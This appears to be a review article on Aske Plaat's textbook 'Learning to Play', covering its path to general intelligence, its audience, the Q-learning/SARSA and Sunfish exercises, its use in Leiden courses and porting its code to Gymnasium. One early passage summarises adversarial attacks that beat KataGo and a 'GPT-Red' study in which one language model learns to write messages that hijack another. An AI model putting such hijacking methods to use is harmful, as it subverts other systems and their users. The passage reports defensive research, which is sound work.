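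### From narrow to general intelligence

Plaat sees AlphaZero as a limited hint of general intelligence. The same method can learn different games, but a network trained on Go cannot play chess. People also had to design the inputs and outputs for each game.

Chapter 8 looks for the next *Drosophila*, or standard test problem for AI, among games that are more like ordinary life. Poker has hidden cards and bluffing. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands. It learned through self-play, without a neural network, by reducing regret, a measure of how much better other choices would have done. StarCraft, a real-time war game, adds a partly hidden map, many units to coordinate and an estimated 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat two top players in 2018, first learned from human games and then played against a league of other versions of itself. Both programs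 used self-play, but neither used AlphaZero's exact method. Plaat expects cooperation to matter more in future and lists it, alongside the need for fewer examples, as the second main challenge.

Later work has exposed a weakness in the self-play curriculum. A program that plays only itself may never meet the odd strategies that would beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit KataGo, another product of self-play, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The attackers win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though amateurs can easily beat them, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. Human experts can use the same method against KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested training on hand-made positions, repeated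 training against new attackers, and a different network design as defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood freshly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same "cyclic" attack. Plaat mentions attacks of this kind in simulated robotics, but does not consider what they might mean for Go.

The general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 were a larger step towards general intelligence than Plaat expected when he forecast that the steps "will be small". They learn first from a vast amount of human text and then by reinforcement learning. This is closer to AlphaGo, which also started from human examples, than to AlphaGo Zero, which used none. Plaat was right, though, that pretraining and the transfer of knowledge between tasks were routes to generality. Self-play is also used to train these models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one language model learns to write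 messages that hijack another, while the other learns to resist them. The defender's resistance rose fairly steadily, including on tests outside its training, and training against several defenders made the attacks more varied.

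## Whom was the book written for, and how has it been received and used in teaching?

Plaat wrote the book for a graduate course in AI. Readers need a general undergraduate background in computer science and some programming experience, preferably in Python. Some undergraduate AI helps, but Plaat introduces reinforcement learning and neural networks from the beginning. Although AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised chips, he promises that readers without "Google-scale compute power" will be able to build a working self-learning program by the end of the book.

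Springer, the publisher, also recommends the book to advanced undergraduates, professionals who apply machine learning or develop games, and anyone interested in the philosophical side of AI. Undergraduates should be able to follow it. Chapter 3 even explains recursion, using a picture that contains itself, and introduces exploration with the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood looking for a shorter way to the supermarket.

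The book offers less to philosophical readers, since only chapters 2 and 8 discuss intelligence at length, in about 55 of the 254 pages before the appendices in Plaat's pre-print. Springer also suggests the book for courses on evolutionary computing, although no chapter or main section covers that subject.

### One semester, with few proofs

The chapters build on each other, and a class should be able to cover them all in one semester. For teachers who want to start with the technical material, Plaat suggests moving chapters 2 and 8 to the end. Teachers who are short of time can skip the sections marked with a star. The four main starred sections take up 37 pages and cover improvements to MCTS, deep reinforcement learning and self-play, and more advanced types of neural network.

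Readers who skip the starred sections miss the introduction to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly instead of only learning what each action is worth. Two years later, PPO was on the main list of topics for Plaat's course.

The book has few proofs because Plaat wants to give readers the intuition they need to apply an algorithm. He refers them to the literature for the mathematics. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. Plaat mentions that researchers have proved that this converges to the optimal values, but gives pseudocode instead of the proof. This is a reasonable choice for students who will spend most of their time programming. Those who want to know why a method converges, or why it sometimes doesn't, will need a more theoretical book, and Plaat recommends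 one by Sutton and Barto and another by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis.

Each chapter ends with short questions, programming exercises, a summary and notes on the literature. Chapter 3 has 16 questions and chapter 4 has 24, all meant to be answered in one sentence. Most test whether the reader remembers a definition, such as that of a killer move. One is whether Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1996 in Philadelphia or in 1997 in New York. Both answers are defensible, since Deep Blue won a game in 1996 and the match in 1997.

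### Taxis and a very short chess program

The programming exercises are more demanding. In the taxi exercise, students compare two ways of learning a table of action values. The taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger in any of five places (including the taxi) and the destination in any of four, which makes 500 states. With six actions in each state, the table has 3,000 entries. The taxi earns 20 points for a delivery, and loses 1 point for every action and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off.

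The two methods are Q-learning and SARSA, whose name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Both choose a random action 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning updates a value from the best next action, while SARSA uses the next action the program will take.

Suppose a move currently has a value of 0 and costs 1 point. The best action in the next state is worth 10, but the program happens to explore one worth −10. With Plaat's learning rate of 0.2 and discount factor of 0.7, the new values are:

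- Q-learning: 0 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0) = 1.2
- SARSA: 0 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.7 × (−10) − 0) = −1.6

SARSA lowers its estimate of a good move when a bad random move follows it. In one exercise, students have to decide whether SARSA or Q-learning is better, by what criteria, and how many runs they need for a statistically significant answer. Plaat partly answers this just before the exercise, where he writes that Q-learning tends to find better policies.

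For chapter 4, students take apart Sunfish, a chess program by Thomas Ahle with only 111 lines of Python. They remove its transposition table, change the order in which it searches moves, or alter the values it gives to pieces on particular squares. They then play the new version against the old one and calculate the difference in Elo rating. The formula for the expected score of a player rated R₁ against one rated R₂ is

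E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Plaat asks how many games such a tournament needs, and the number can be discouragingly large. If a change makes the program 20 points stronger, it should score 52.9% against the old version. Ignoring draws, it takes about 1,200 games to distinguish that score from luck at the usual 95% level. At the 10 seconds a move that Plaat suggests, and 80 moves a game, the tournament would run for eleven days. A student who removes something important from the program will see the effect much sooner. The exercise is valuable partly because it shows why chess programmers need so much computer time to confirm small improvements.

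### The course at Leiden

Springer describes the material as "class-tested", and Leiden University's course guides support this. In 2019–20, before the book was published, Leiden's master's course *Reinforcement Learning* required a pre-print of it. The course's five topics (Q-learning, alpha-beta, MCTS, DQN and AlphaGo) match chapters 3 to 7. Students were expected to spend 70 of their 168 hours on programming assignments and 26 in lectures. Sutton and Barto's textbook was optional.

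Leiden University kept the pre-print as required reading in 2020–21. By 2022–23, it had replaced the pre-print with Plaat's next textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which remained the required book in 2023–24 and 2024–25. In 2025–26, the university added a 2024 survey of reasoning in large language models by Plaat, Annie Wong and colleagues.

| Year | Required reading | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
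| 2019–20 | *Learning to Play* (pre-print) | four programming reports, 25% each |
| 2020–21 | *Learning to Play* (pre-print) | exam 20%, four reports 20% each |
| 2022–23 to 2024–25 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | exam 50%, assignments 50% |
| 2025–26 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the survey | exam 50%, assignments 50% |
| Spring 2027 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the survey | four assignments, no exam |

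Plaat and Felix Kleuker will teach the 2027 course. The course will drop its exam and return to the arrangement of 2019–20, except that, according to Leiden University, students will do the assignments in pairs and a teaching assistant will grade each one in a short interview.

In 2021–22, a more elementary course at Leiden University, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, also listed *Learning to Play*, alongside Sutton and Barto's textbook and a course reader. The course builds on two bachelor's courses and concentrates on problems small enough for their values to be stored in a table.

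### How the 2022 book differs

Leiden University still recommends *Learning to Play* as reading for the master's course, explaining that it also covers classical search algorithms, while the newer book covers only learning methods. The course's list of topics changed accordingly. It no longer includes alpha-beta or a separate entry for MCTS, although AlphaGo is hard to explain without MCTS.

The course added policy-based methods such as PPO, model-based learning (in which a program uses a model of its environment to plan), and games with several players, such as poker and StarCraft. It also added hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a task into smaller ones, and meta-learning, which uses experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. *Learning to Play* touches on several of these subjects, but mostly in the starred sections and the last chapter.

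The entry requirements also changed. In 2019–20 Leiden strongly advised students to know games such as chess and Go, but from 2022–23 it required good familiarity with deep learning. *Learning to Play* introduces neural networks in 20 pages of chapter 6, while the newer book covers this material in an appendix. Leiden used to give a refresher lecture based on that appendix but stopped because few students wanted it.

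The 2022 book is therefore a poor substitute for anyone who wants to know how chess programs search, or who has never studied neural networks. It is the better choice for someone who already knows deep learning and is more interested in robots than in board games.

### Reception outside Leiden

There is little evidence that other universities adopted *Learning to Play*. Linköping University's *Reading list for Reinforcement Learning, TDDE78, 2026* (2026) includes only one book by Plaat, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

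The most detailed reader response is from John Weatherwax, who worked through the end-of-chapter exercises and published his solutions and code. His solutions are useful to people studying without a teaching assistant to check their work. On his page about Plaat's book, he calls it "a very nice introduction" and praises the logical order of the topics, but this is one reader's opinion, and he gives few reasons for it.

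A general web search turns up no scholarly review of the book, but such a search can miss the specialist journals and databases where textbook reviews often appear.

### Using the book in 2026

The book's Python examples are now more dated than its explanations. The taxi exercise depends on Gym, a collection of practice environments from OpenAI. Gym has not been maintained since 2022 and does not support version 2 of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's replacement, Gymnasium.

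Plaat's taxi program will not run in Gymnasium as printed. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* explains most of the necessary changes:

| In the book | In Gymnasium |
|---|---|
| `import gym` | `import gymnasium as gym` |
| `gym.make("Taxi-v2")` | `gym.make("Taxi-v4")` |
| `state = env.reset()` | `state, info = env.reset()` |
| `next_state, reward, done, info = env.step(action)` | `next_state, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)` |

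The program also needs the line `done = terminated or truncated` after each step, and anyone who wants to watch the taxi must choose a display mode when creating the environment. Version 3 of the taxi environment corrected the map, according to the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* page, so results may differ slightly from those of the version Plaat used. Version 4 followed on 22 April 2026 and fixed an optional setting for rain, according to the foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026).

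The last row of the table reflects a problem with the old library, Gym, which used the same signal, `done`, whether the taxi had delivered its passenger or run out of time. The two cases need different updates because no more rewards follow a delivery, while a taxi that runs out of time is still in a state with some value. Programs that treated every ending as final therefore learned wrong values.

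Plaat's program avoids this mistake. It always adds the discounted value of the next state, which is correct when time runs out. After a delivery, that value is zero, because the table starts at zero and the program never acts in those final states. Students can make the changes above without editing the learning rule.

The book's successor, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has the same difficulty. Taresin (2024), in *Taxi-V3 OpenAI Gym Environment Update*, rewrote a taxi program from that book to work with Gymnasium. The small minimax examples in chapter 4 of *Learning to Play* use only plain Python, so changes to Gym do not affect them.

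The October 2026 posting on arXiv did not update Plaat's book. The arXiv record shows a single version and mentions no revisions. The preface is still dated April 2020, and the preface, table of contents and description of the intended readers all match those in the August 2020 pre-print. The taxi program still specifies version 2, and the book still has the wrong month for the Lee Sedol match and the old description of Stockfish. Readers who find the book on arXiv should treat it as a work of 2020.
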